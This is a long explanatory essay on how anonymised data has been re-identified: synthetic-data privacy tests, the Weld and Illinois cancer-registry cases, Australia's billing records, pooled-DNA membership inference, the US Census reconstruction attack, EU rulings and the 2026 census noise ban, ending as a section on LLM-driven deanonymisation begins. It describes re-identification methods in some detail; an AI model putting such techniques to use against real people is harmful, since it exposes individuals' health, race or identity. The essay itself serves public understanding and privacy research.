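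Sellers of synthetic data often check its privacy by measuring how closely it resembles the real data. In a common test, the synthetic records pass if they are no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older kinds of model, and nearly all passed. They then attacked the records of the 100 most exposed people in each of three real datasets. For some of these people, the attacker had a better than 80 percent chance of telling a dataset made with their record from one made without it. In one case, they tested everyone and found that about 20 percent of people were noticeably at risk, so the problem wasn't limited to outliers.

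The test measures how different the new records look from the old ones, not whether someone could recover the old ones. If a company added $50,000 to every salary in a file, the new records would look quite different, but anyone who knew what it had done could subtract the $50,000. Many researchers don't measure privacy at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) cites a review of 92 papers in which 78 discussed using synthetic data for privacy and only 39 measured it.

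One method of this kind, Avatar, creates each artificial patient by blending real patients who resemble one another. Its inventors said it carried "no risk of reidentification", and hospitals and government agencies use a commercial version. Researchers have used Avatar to release data on people with multiple sclerosis, blending only two patients at a time. If you plot the records as points, each artificial patient then lies roughly on the line between two real ones. You can find such a line by looking for three artificial patients that line up, and a real patient is likely to be where two of these lines cross.

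Georgi Ganev and colleagues had already used this geometry against a similar method called SMOTE. In tests on eight datasets, every record they reconstructed was real, and they recovered an average of 85 percent of the records they were looking for. In *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), Lautraite, Allard and colleagues adapted the attack to Avatar and reconstructed a significant part of a breast tumour dataset. This result is hard to reconcile with "no risk", although it doesn't show how many of the multiple sclerosis patients' records someone could recover.

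### Why the repairs kept failing

Most of these methods were designed to stop known attacks. k-anonymity was a response to matching on quasi-identifiers, l-diversity to groups whose members all had the same sensitive value, and each kind of noise in Diffix to a particular way of combining queries. To get past them, a new attack only had to differ from those already known. In Diffix, the noise that blocked one attack made the next one possible.

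The methods also relied on guesses about what attackers could find out. The edX team guessed wrong about certificates, and Ohm's administrator overlooked race. The methods for releasing files had no way to measure what several releases revealed in combination. The edX file had this problem within a single release, because the team checked each course separately.

In *What anonymization techniques can you trust?*, a privacy consultant who writes as Ted concludes that blocking known attacks is never enough and recommends differential privacy, because its guarantee also covers future attacks. But the guarantee holds only if the software implements differential privacy correctly, and the programs that Stadler and colleagues first tested did not.

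Defenders reply that each repair still made attacks harder, and much of the evidence supports them. Finding Weld took a twenty-dollar voter roll, while Cohen spent six times as much, searched by hand for 135 students and found three. Larger groups reduced the damage from combining releases. The attacks on Diffix required hundreds of questions or detailed knowledge of the target, and Gadotti and colleagues themselves suggested that the company could charge for each question and watch for suspicious patterns. *SynQP* (2026) found that differential privacy consistently lowered the measured risks of synthetic health data and kept them below a regulatory threshold of 0.09, although the test used simulated patients.

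But an attack usually takes the most work the first time. Cohen and Gadotti's team both published their code, so the next attacker can build on it. Aircloak could respond to a new attack by changing its system, because it kept control of the data. Harvard and MIT could only replace the file on their website, and anyone who had downloaded the original could keep it.

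## Laws, incentives and the treatment of people who tested the data

In most anonymised releases, including the edX file, the organisation benefited from calling its data anonymous, while the people in the data bore the risk that it was not.

Labelling data anonymous was valuable because it removed legal duties. An organisation that holds personal data in the European Union needs a legal basis for using it, has to tell people how it uses their data, and can't keep it indefinitely. These duties don't apply to anonymous data, which the holder can sell, share or keep as it likes. HIPAA has a similar exemption for American health records.

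Profit wasn't always the motive for releasing data. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney counted 33 US states that gave away or sold records of hospital stays, often because state law required it. HIPAA doesn't bind states when they release these records, and only three of the 33 met its standard. Washington charged $50 for its file, so it can't have made much money from it. Medical researchers also wanted such data, and their work benefits patients in general.

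Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from any of these databases. But most people don't know the databases exist, and it is unclear whom they would complain to. If an employer matched a hospital record to a job applicant and rejected her, she would probably never find out why.

Data holders therefore had little reason to test their own files. They could lose the "anonymised" label if a test found a problem, while a holder that hadn't tested could truthfully say it knew of none. HIPAA's Safe Harbor may even have discouraged testing, since one of its conditions is that the holder has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Some holders did invite tests, including the UK's statistics office and the organisers of the Heritage Health Prize. Staff could also lose their jobs once newspapers had reported a failure, as happened at AOL.

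### Sweeney's unpublished experiments

By Sweeney's count, more than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the Weld case, although HHS cited it when proposing the Privacy Rule. She recalls that computer science journals wouldn't print a re-identification experiment unless it came with a technical solution, and that editors at health policy journals feared such papers would make data sharing harder. Funders wanted a promise that the results would probably show no risk, or that a new theory would solve the problem. This is Sweeney's account, and the editors might give different reasons, but Narayanan and Felten reported similar trouble with reviewers.

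The gap in the literature affected the later debate. According to Sweeney, the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz argued that no actual re-identifications had occurred, and El Emam's team could find only 14 published attacks. The US health department's test on Safe Harbor data, one of the few with official backing, essentially repeated Sweeney's attack on Weld. Sweeney objected that it had ignored other strategies, which might have worked better on data without the details her attack had used. Her team's later results in Maine support this.

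### The Illinois cancer registry

Sweeney couldn't publish her most accurate attack either, because a judge had sealed the method. In 1997 the *Southern Illinoisan*, a daily newspaper, asked the Illinois health department for the date of diagnosis and postcode of each neuroblastoma case in the state's cancer registry since 1985. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, affects about nine in a million children. The newspaper wanted to know whether cases clustered in particular places. The department refused, and the newspaper sued. *Southern Illinoisan v. The Illinois Department of Public Health*, the state Supreme Court's 2006 decision, available on FindLaw, describes what followed.

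The department asked Sweeney whether she could identify the patients. She used a laptop, ordinary spreadsheet software and about $2,000 worth of data, and gave the right name for 18 of 20 cases. For the other two she gave a pair of names, one of which was right. She had first read about the symptoms and treatment of neuroblastoma, then searched files of up to a million records for a factor that the cases had in common. The first factor she tried matched far too many people, so she had to find another. The registry's details narrowed her search to certain postcodes and let her check the results.

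The trial judge sealed the steps of her method in case they served as an "instruction book". He then ordered the department to release the data, because he thought ordinary people couldn't do what she had done. An appeal court agreed, and complained that the department hadn't shown whether two people in Illinois or two thousand could repeat her experiment. The Supreme Court upheld the order. State law protected any group of facts that "tends to lead to the identity" of a patient, but the court decided that this covered only facts the general public could use to identify someone.

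Reasonable arguments supported this reading. Freedom of information law put the burden of proof on the department, and its only evidence that members of the public could do what Sweeney had done was her own opinion. If one expert's success were always enough to keep data secret, the state could withhold almost anything, including evidence that an unusual number of children in one town had cancer.

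But the court had chosen a weak threat model, or set of assumptions about who might attack, what they know and what they can do. One skilled person can identify the patients and publish their names, even if their neighbours couldn't. The patients' protection was practical obscurity, which lasts only while finding someone takes too much time or skill. The judge who sealed the method evidently understood that a set of instructions would remove much of that protection. The courts also relied on an order forbidding the newspaper to identify anyone, but it didn't bind other people who might request the same records. In February 2007 a member of the Illinois General Assembly introduced a bill to make some of the registry's details confidential and release them to researchers after an ethics review (Illinois General Assembly, 2007).

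### Australia's billing records

On 1 August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published medical billing records for a tenth of the population. The records covered claims for medical services since 1984 and for subsidised medicines since 2003. The national privacy regulator later accepted that the department had apparently acted in good faith, believing that it had protected everyone's privacy (OAIC 2018).

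The department had encrypted the ID numbers of doctors and other providers. It hadn't described the method in detail, but Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of Melbourne University guessed how it worked and used the file to check. They could decrypt the ID of every provider of medical services, as Computerworld's *Investigation launched after health department data privacy snafu* reported. They recommended that agencies publish their methods so that outsiders could test them before anyone used them on real data.

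The Attorney-General, George Brandis, responded by announcing that the government would make it a crime to re-identify the data it released. Computerworld's *Up to two years' prison for re-identifying govt datasets* (2016) described the bill he introduced in October. It would apply retrospectively from 29 September, about two weeks before the Senate saw it. Unlike the general provisions of the Privacy Act, it covered individuals and small businesses, and it would let a minister decide which organisations to exempt. Brandis also wanted to punish anyone who encouraged re-identification or published the results, according to Computerworld's *Government hasn't given up on 're-identification' bill*.

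The government wanted to protect its open-data policy as well as its reputation. In December 2015 it had committed to publishing more of its data as a national resource, as the Parliament of Australia described in its inquiry into the bill. It could not easily continue doing so if companies were free to identify the people in each release. But many security researchers objected to the bill, because they find weaknesses by attacking systems. The Register's *Privacy Commissioner, infosec boffins, call for reform of anti-hack Bill* (2016) noted that journalists and government staff appeared to be exempt.

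Most members of the Senate committee that examined the bill wanted to pass it, as Computerworld's *Labor, Greens oppose move to criminalise data re-identification* (2017) reported. In their dissenting report to the Parliament of Australia, the Labor and Greens members argued that the bill discouraged research in the public interest and objected to creating a crime retrospectively. Parliament never passed the bill, which lapsed in 2019.

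In December 2017 the same three researchers reported that they could also identify patients in the file, which described 2.9 million people. They had linked the unencrypted parts of the records to known facts, such as a person's year of birth and medical procedures. iTnews' *Health breached privacy law in open data bungle* noted that this attack hadn't required decryption.

The privacy regulator announced in March 2018 that the risk of someone identifying providers was "not sufficiently low" and that the department had breached the Privacy Act (Nally, *Dept of Health to improve data privacy*, 2018). It did not find that the department had unlawfully disclosed patients' information. The department gave the regulator a formal promise (Department of Health, *Undertaking to the Australian Information Commissioner*, 2018). Under the government's bill, a researcher who exposed the same kind of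 mistake without an exemption could have gone to prison.

### The British offence

The UK created a similar offence in its Data Protection Act 2018, but gave testers more protection. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Ministers added a defence for testing while the bill was in Parliament, after security researchers complained.

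To use this defence, a tester must have been checking how well the de-identification worked and must not have intended to cause damage or distress. She must also have reasonably believed that the test was in the public interest. She must notify the organisation or the Information Commissioner of the test without undue delay, and within 72 hours if feasible.

A legal defence is better for testers than an exemption that a minister can refuse, but they still have to act first and prove the defence in court if prosecuted. Laws against re-identifying people in anonymised data probably restrain companies and their employees more than they restrain criminals, who don't report what they find. If these laws also deter testers, data holders will learn of fewer weaknesses.

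### Pooled DNA

Geneticists reacted to a new attack much faster. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was publishing summary statistics from studies that compared the DNA of people with and without a disease. The statistics showed how common a particular variant was in each group at each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome, but included no individual records. Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could still work out whether that person was in one of the groups.

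For each position j, they calculated

D(j) = |Y(j) − P(j)| − |Y(j) − M(j)|

Y(j) is the frequency of the variant in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies of most of their DNA. P(j) is its frequency in a similar reference population, and M(j) is its frequency in the group. D is positive if the person resembles the group more than the reference population. For example, if both of the person's copies have a variant whose frequency is 30 percent in the reference population and 32 percent in the group, D is 0.70 − 0.68, or 0.02.

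One such result provides almost no evidence. In a group of 1,000 people, each member shifts the frequencies by less than 0.1 percentage points, while chance typically shifts a frequency near 30 percent by about 1 point. But the chance shifts go in both directions and mostly cancel over hundreds of thousands of positions, whereas a member's DNA always shifts the group's frequencies towards her profile. The average of D can therefore reveal that she is in the group. Homer's team detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA in a mixture. If everyone in the group had a particular disease, an attacker would learn that she had it too.

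In late August 2008, within days of the paper's publication, NIH withdrew the statistics from public view and made researchers apply for access. Netflix, by contrast, had announced a second contest after Narayanan and Shmatikov published their attack. NIH reopened most of the statistics in November 2018 but kept the controls for studies that institutions considered sensitive, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions.

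Ten years of restrictions now look excessive. The attacker needs the target's DNA profile, which may already reveal more about her health than her presence in a study would. In 2009 Rosemary Braun and colleagues found that the method could wrongly place people in a group, especially if the reference population was a poor match or the person had a relative in the study. That year, Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues calculated how many positions a study could publish before an attacker could reliably detect its members. NIH could have used that work to reopen some of the data much earlier.

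The initial closure is easier to defend. Nobody had worked out these limits in August 2008, and NIH could restore access later but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. NIH reopened the statistics in 2018 because it judged that their value to research outweighed a small risk, not because the attack had become harder. Millions of people had bought consumer DNA tests by then, so attackers had more profiles to use.

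### Official opinions, 2010 to 2014

Other official bodies took longer to respond. In December 2010, a few months after Ohm's article, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that the distinction between personally identifiable information and other consumer data was losing significance. The commission's final report, in March 2012, set three conditions for treating data as outside its privacy framework. A company should take reasonable steps to de-identify the data, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and make anyone who receives it promise the same in a contract. These conditions moved away from release-and-forget, since the company remained responsible for what it and its customers did with the data.

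In May 2014, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered anonymisation somewhat useful as an extra safeguard, but expected better re-identification methods to defeat it soon. It did not see anonymisation as "a useful basis for policy", and advised the government to pay more attention to how people used data and less to how they collected it.

A month earlier, the EU's Article 29 Working Party, which represented national data protection regulators, had published its Opinion 05/2014. The Working Party examined techniques including added noise, k-anonymity, l-diversity and differential privacy, and found that none was certain to prevent singling out, linkage and inference, the three risks that Diffix's makers said they had ruled out. It still thought that a data holder could anonymise data by choosing methods to suit the case and continuing to check for new risks.

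By 2014, 17 years after Sweeney told Massachusetts legislators about the Weld case, official experts in the US and Europe had stopped treating anonymisation as a guarantee. But they disagreed about how much to rely on it, and their opinions did not change the exemptions in HIPAA and EU law.

### Anonymous data in current EU law

The EU's highest court has since confirmed that coded (pseudonymised) data can be anonymous for some of the people who hold it. The case arose from the 2017 failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of these comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who had written them, and several complained.

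The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling known as EDPS v SRB. The court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If Deloitte, which received the comments from the SRB, had no realistic way to identify who wrote them, they could be anonymous for Deloitte and personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data when it collected them.

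The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), applied this reasoning in draft guidelines adopted in July 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identifying someone must be "insignificant in reality" for data to be anonymous, but it need not be zero. Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it, so the same file may be anonymous for a research institute but personal for the hospital that supplied it. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

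In other respects the draft is strict. A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so a low average isn't enough. A company counts as able to re-identify people if it could easily hire someone with the skill. Under that rule, the Illinois court couldn't have dismissed Sweeney's attack on the ground that ordinary people lacked her training. The EDPB also warns against assuming that attackers have no motive. It generally expects people to obey a legal ban on re-identification unless there is evidence that they won't, but it treats a contract only as a supplement to technical protection. The FTC had given contracts a larger role in 2012.

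In the draft, the board also accepts that anonymisation can weaken over time. If the likelihood of re-identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again and the holder is accountable for how it handles the data. The board therefore recommends reassessing the risk periodically, but doesn't expect holders to redo assessments made under the 2014 opinion. Reassessment is of little use once the holder has published the file.

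Judging each holder separately gives companies a new way to argue that their data is anonymous. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the board itself warns such assessments can wrongly find data to be anonymous. The health data company IQVIA tried the argument in France, where it ran two databases drawing on about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. The French regulator had authorised both on conditions that protected patients. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the company had never disputed that the data was personal until the SRB judgment, after which it argued that the data was anonymous and the rules didn't apply. The regulator disagreed, because each patient had a unique code attached to a detailed record that someone could combine with public information. In May 2026 it fined the company €5 million for breaching the conditions and for other failings.

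Italy's regulator fined another IQVIA company €7 million in September 2026 over a database of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) explains that a permanent code linked each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests over time, much as AOL's numbers had linked its users' searches. Combined with birth year, sex and location, these linked records made it possible to single patients out. Because the data was personal, IQVIA had duties that it did not adequately meet: to have a legal basis for using the data, inform the patients, limit how long it kept their records, and assess the risks to them.

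*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the doctors supplied records for the database in return for free software, and that IQVIA used the records in studies, some of them for drug companies. Two assessments had rated the risk of re-identification as low, but IQVIA had commissioned both from a company in its own group. One of them used k-anonymity, and the regulator objected that this method covers only some of the details in a record. Doctors had also typed names and addresses into free-text fields, and IQVIA hadn't checked what its software extracted, so the database contained information that directly identified about 3,370 patients.

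The regulator considered it enough that IQVIA could have re-identified patients, whether or not it meant to. This is a much lower standard than the proof of harm US officials looked for in 1977. The fine comes to about €7 per patient, and IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). To keep using the database, IQVIA must comply with data protection law within 120 days. Alternatively, the regulator would let the doctors anonymise the records themselves, under safeguards it has specified.

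## The US census: an agency attacks its own protection

Unlike most data holders, the US Census Bureau looked for weaknesses in data it had already released. In 2019 its researchers reported that they had attacked the 2010 census, starting from tables anyone could download, and that the census's protection had failed.

That protection was mainly record swapping, which Dalenius and Reiss had proposed in 1978. Before compiling its tables, the Bureau swapped a small share of households with similar households nearby, so some families appeared in the wrong place. It had done this since the 1990 census, and kept the rate and details secret in case someone used them to undo the swaps.

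The Bureau then had stricter rules for microdata, which are individual records, than for tables. It released microdata for only a tenth of the population and identified no area in them with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and a block can have just one resident. In all, it published more than 150 billion numbers, almost 500 for each of the 309 million people in the census.

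The Census Bureau had assumed that combining people's data into tables would hide individuals. Dinur and Nissim's theorem gave it a reason to doubt this, and its chief scientist, John Abowd, presented that reason to other statisticians in a conference talk, *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem* (Abowd, 2018). His team wanted to know whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the tables.

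### From tables back to people

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, describe how the attack worked. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, covering sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The unknowns are the numbers of people of each kind in a block, such as Black women aged 55 to 59. Every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, so every count is an equation. These are a few of the counts for one block in Jefferson County, Alabama:

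| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 |
| Hispanic people | 0 |
| Men aged 67–69 | 1 |
| White men aged 67–69 | 1 |
| Women aged 55–59 | 3 |
| White women aged 55–59 | 1 |
| Black women aged 55–59 | 2 |

The only man in his late sixties must therefore be white and not Hispanic. Only one set of 16 records fits the counts in all the tables. Larger blocks have too many equations to solve by hand, but commercial software can find a set of records that satisfies them.

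A solution is more useful to an attacker who knows that no other solution exists. The researchers therefore calculated the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. For 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, that share was zero, so only one solution existed. Across the whole country it was at most 20.1 percent. An attacker could do the same calculation using only the published tables. The calculation uses 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges after that.

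The attack recovers the swapped records, so the researchers also compared its output with people's original answers. About 92 percent of the reconstructed records matched an original record with ages grouped, and 47 percent with exact ages. In blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau had swapped a larger share of records, the match rate with ages grouped was 74 percent.

These records still had no names. To add them, the researchers matched block, sex and age against lists of names and addresses that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. They counted a match as confirmed if the person, block, sex, age or age group, race and ethnicity all agreed with the confidential census. They also simulated an attacker with perfect information by taking names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself.

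| Attacker's information | Matches | Confirmed matches | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lists | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| Perfect information | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

An earlier version of the experiment confirmed 52 million matches with the commercial lists, a figure people still often quote. Hullman (2021) reports in *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* that Abowd called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

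### Could guessing do as well?

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disputed all three adjectives. In that earlier version, 46.48 percent of the reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but the Bureau hadn't calculated how many would have matched by chance. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), they filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with randomly chosen people. A random combination of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6 percent of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's 46.48 percent.

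Other results also suggested that the matches were due to chance. The Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where a random guess is more likely to match someone, although small blocks ought to be easier to reconstruct. In another experiment the Bureau swapped half of all households, and the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. The Bureau concluded that swapping gave little protection, but Ruggles and Van Riper thought it more likely that most of the matches had been coincidences.

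Muralidhar, a specialist in data confidentiality, argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Paul Francis, one of the designers of Diffix, thought the Bureau had confused re-identification with ordinary statistical inference. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), he suggested that the Bureau look for cases in which the attack revealed substantially more than the statistics were meant to reveal.

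The critics also doubted that anyone would be harmed. The census asks about age, sex, race, Hispanic origin, family relationships and home ownership, and Ruggles and Van Riper pointed out that much of this is available from voter rolls and property records. They considered it implausible that an outsider would put so much work into reconstructing the data. In a reply to Hullman, Ruggles added that an investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data was wrong.

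### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues found a fault in the simulation. It let any number of random guesses match the same person, so if a block had one woman of 40, ten guesses of "woman, 40" would all count as correct. The Bureau's method allowed only one match per person. But when they tested random guessing by the Bureau's method, guessing did about as well as the reconstruction overall, and slightly better with the commercial lists. So the critics were right that the headline totals showed very little.

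The researchers' main reply was that the totals hide the people most at risk. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "white" for everyone is right 90 percent of the time, and it reveals nothing private about the nine, because the tables would show a mostly white block even without any one of their answers. But the guess is wrong about the tenth resident. If an attacker gets her race right, that information must have come from her own census form.

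The researchers therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common answer in their block. They narrowed this to people who were the only ones of their sex and age group there, in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often an attacker with perfect information about names, addresses, sexes and ages would be right about race and ethnicity:

| Method | All matched people | Unique people who differ from their neighbours |
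|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's answers | 66.3% | 20.2% |

This is the kind of case Francis had asked for, and chance can't explain it. It also answers Ruggles's objection, because an investigator could tell from the tables alone which reconstructed records were certain to match the Bureau's swapped file.

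The group is fairly small, however, at 3.4 million people. According to the paper's summary, an attacker can infer the answers of all of them, but the attack found matching records for 2.4 million and inferred the answers of 2.3 million correctly, which is less than 1 percent of the population. Using the commercial lists, it was correct for 560,000 people. Its accuracy was also 95 percent, but the researchers counted only people whom the lists placed in the right block, and a real attacker couldn't have known who those people were. The result therefore applies best to an attacker who already knows where the target lived, such as a relative or an employer.

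Muralidhar's objection fails for the 97 million people in blocks with a single solution, at least when the records use age groups. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a later critique, observed that the Bureau shifted to age groups after Muralidhar showed that its estimates of exact age were little better than random. That is a fair complaint about the original claims, but an attacker who knows the target's age doesn't need to reconstruct it, and 44 percent of people are unique in their block by sex and age or age group.

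The Bureau's case on harm is weaker, because its example was race, which anyone who meets a person can usually guess. Abowd and colleagues replied that race was only an example, and that a larger attack could reveal whether a couple was of the same sex, whether a child was adopted or whether a household had more people than its lease allowed. This is plausible, since the Bureau had published household tables too, but the researchers didn't try to reconstruct households.

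### Noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, adding random noise to all counts below the state level. It kept state populations exact because they determine each state's seats in Congress. Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the new method, but the court refused to block it.

In June 2021 the Bureau set epsilon at 19.61 for the tables that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It had used lower values in trial files, but users had complained about the errors. At an epsilon of 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. At 17.14, it can be about 28 million times as likely, so the guarantee rules out very little in the worst case. The Bureau also used a variant of the definition that allows a tiny probability of exceeding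 even this limit.

The better evidence that the system protects people comes from a test. The researchers ran the 2020 system and two rates of swapping on the 2010 data, then repeated their attack. For the unique people who differed from their neighbours, the attacker was right this often:

| Protection applied to the 2010 data | Attacker correct |
|---|---|
| Swapping 5% of households | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 77.9% |
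| 2020 system | 21.8% |

The last figure is about what guessing in proportion to the block's answers would achieve. But the researchers had designed this attack for the 2010 tables. They didn't report an adaptive attack on the 2020 system, meaning one designed with knowledge of how that system worked. Several of them had also helped to build it.

Another option was suppression, which the Bureau had used in 1980. Under the 1980 rules, the Bureau would have had to withhold up to 87.7 percent of the block-level tables for redistricting. States need those tables to draw new districts, which must have roughly equal populations.

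The noise did the most damage to figures for small places, because an error of a few people hardly matters in a city but can double the population of a block. In the test on 2010 data, only 8 percent of the records the 2020 system produced for blocks with fewer than ten people matched a real record, compared with about 77 percent for blocks with at least 1,000. One article was titled *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house*. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that the errors would make the census significantly less useful for social, economic and health research.

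Swapping had also introduced errors. In blocks with fewer than ten people, about a quarter of the 2010 records no longer matched the original answers. But the Bureau had never revealed how much it swapped, and *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) says most users didn't realise anyone had altered the data. For 2020 the Bureau published its source code and released trial versions of the 2010 census with the new noise added, so anyone could compare them with the figures already published. Some of the anger at differential privacy was probably a reaction to seeing errors that the Bureau had hidden before.

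### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, prohibited the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), states that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product". It makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) the preferred protection and allows suppression only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, and the department didn't ask for public comment beforehand, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

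The order doesn't list the banned techniques. The Bureau interprets it as also covering swapping and synthetic data (*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026), which rules out the main protections of the last four censuses. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) says that random rounding of the kind Canada introduced in 1971 is still possible for some products but not for the 2030 census. *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* (Johnson and Bowen) points out that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient.

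Census officials defended the change at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August. They said that noise is hard to justify to users and that the department wanted to maintain trust in federal statistics. They also argued that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question, not a technical one. Hart, an audience member who runs a non-profit that promotes the use of data, agreed and added that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a decision about acceptable risk. Others replied that the department could legitimately put accuracy first, but that statisticians should choose the method.

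The acting director, George Cook, told the conference that the confidentiality law still forbids publishing tables that could be used to re-identify people. If the Bureau can't add noise, it has to publish less. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that the officials conceded they could no longer publish some data the Bureau had previously released. Talking Points Memo also wrote, based on attendees' notes, that whole datasets would be dropped. In Hart's more reassuring account, the officials also promised not to discontinue any product. Both accounts can be true if a product can continue while losing many of its tables.

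Two days later the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of its American Community Survey, the main annual source of local data on income, housing and similar subjects. Quinterno (2026) described the effect on North Carolina in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, and noted that the order had also disrupted planning for the 2030 census.

Redistricting data may lose the most detail. The Bureau last published it without noise in 1980. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the 1980 file had less detail on race, didn't count people of voting age separately and covered individual blocks only in some areas. Abowd, who has since left the Bureau, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the new data unusable (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean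 less data*, 2026). He was defending a system he had championed, but the limited detail in the 1980 file supports his prediction.

On 9 September the Bureau proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The proposal would also exclude non-citizens without a green card from the population totals that determine seats in Congress. The public had until 13 October to comment, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026).

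Plans to drop the race and ethnicity questions had leaked before the Bureau published its proposal. Jarosz and colleagues reported in August that the leaked documents cited the June order as a reason to stop collecting this data. Officials at the August conference denied that the order had political aims. The order's text does not require the Bureau to drop any question, and the Bureau could instead publish answers about race for larger areas.

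### Visible errors, invisible protection

A mayor can see that the census has her town's population wrong, but residents don't notice when their answers stay private. Privacy failures can also be hard to see because, as Jarmin and colleagues point out, the Bureau investigates suspected breaches but generally doesn't confirm them in public. They also quote a state demographer who said that building something like a microdata file from earlier census tables had been possible and was "just a pain in the neck". So at least one expert outside the Bureau already knew that reconstruction was possible, though no scandal had drawn attention to it.

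The Bureau attacked its own data to measure a benefit that nobody could observe directly. This persuaded its leadership but was less convincing to outsiders. Only the Bureau held the answers, so only it could check the matches. Ruggles and Van Riper complained that until April 2021 it had described the experiment only in tweets and slides. The Bureau also led with national totals that guessing could equal, and it published the stronger evidence, about people who differ from their neighbours, only after it had released the 2020 redistricting data.

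The ban has caused different problems, such as the delayed survey. Desfontaines, who also writes as Ted, argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and privacy. Five organisations of demographers, data users and archives warned of less privacy, less usable data or both (PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The outcome depends on how much detail the Bureau removes, and as of August it hadn't announced how it would measure the remaining risk. It plans to publish trial data in 2027.

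## Controlled experiments on anonymised text

The reporters who found Thelma Arnold in 2006 read her searches and followed up the clues by hand. Netflix's file was easier to attack on a large scale because it contained columns of ratings and dates that a computer could compare directly. Forum posts and interviews have no such columns, so someone has to notice the revealing details and work out whom they fit, which takes skill and many hours. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that this is why pseudonymous accounts on sites such as Reddit stayed largely safe for so long. Investigators could identify the people behind them, but saved the effort for important targets.

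This is practical obscurity, the same protection that patients in the Illinois cancer registry had. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026) that the term comes from US law. The EU's highest court recognised something similar in 2014, when it ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. It reasoned that a search engine can invade someone's privacy by gathering facts that are each already public.

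### Testing an attack without exposing anyone

Researchers who match an anonymous account to a named person usually can't confirm the match, as was the case with the Netflix and edX matches, and a correct match exposes someone. Lermen and colleagues avoided these problems in two ways.

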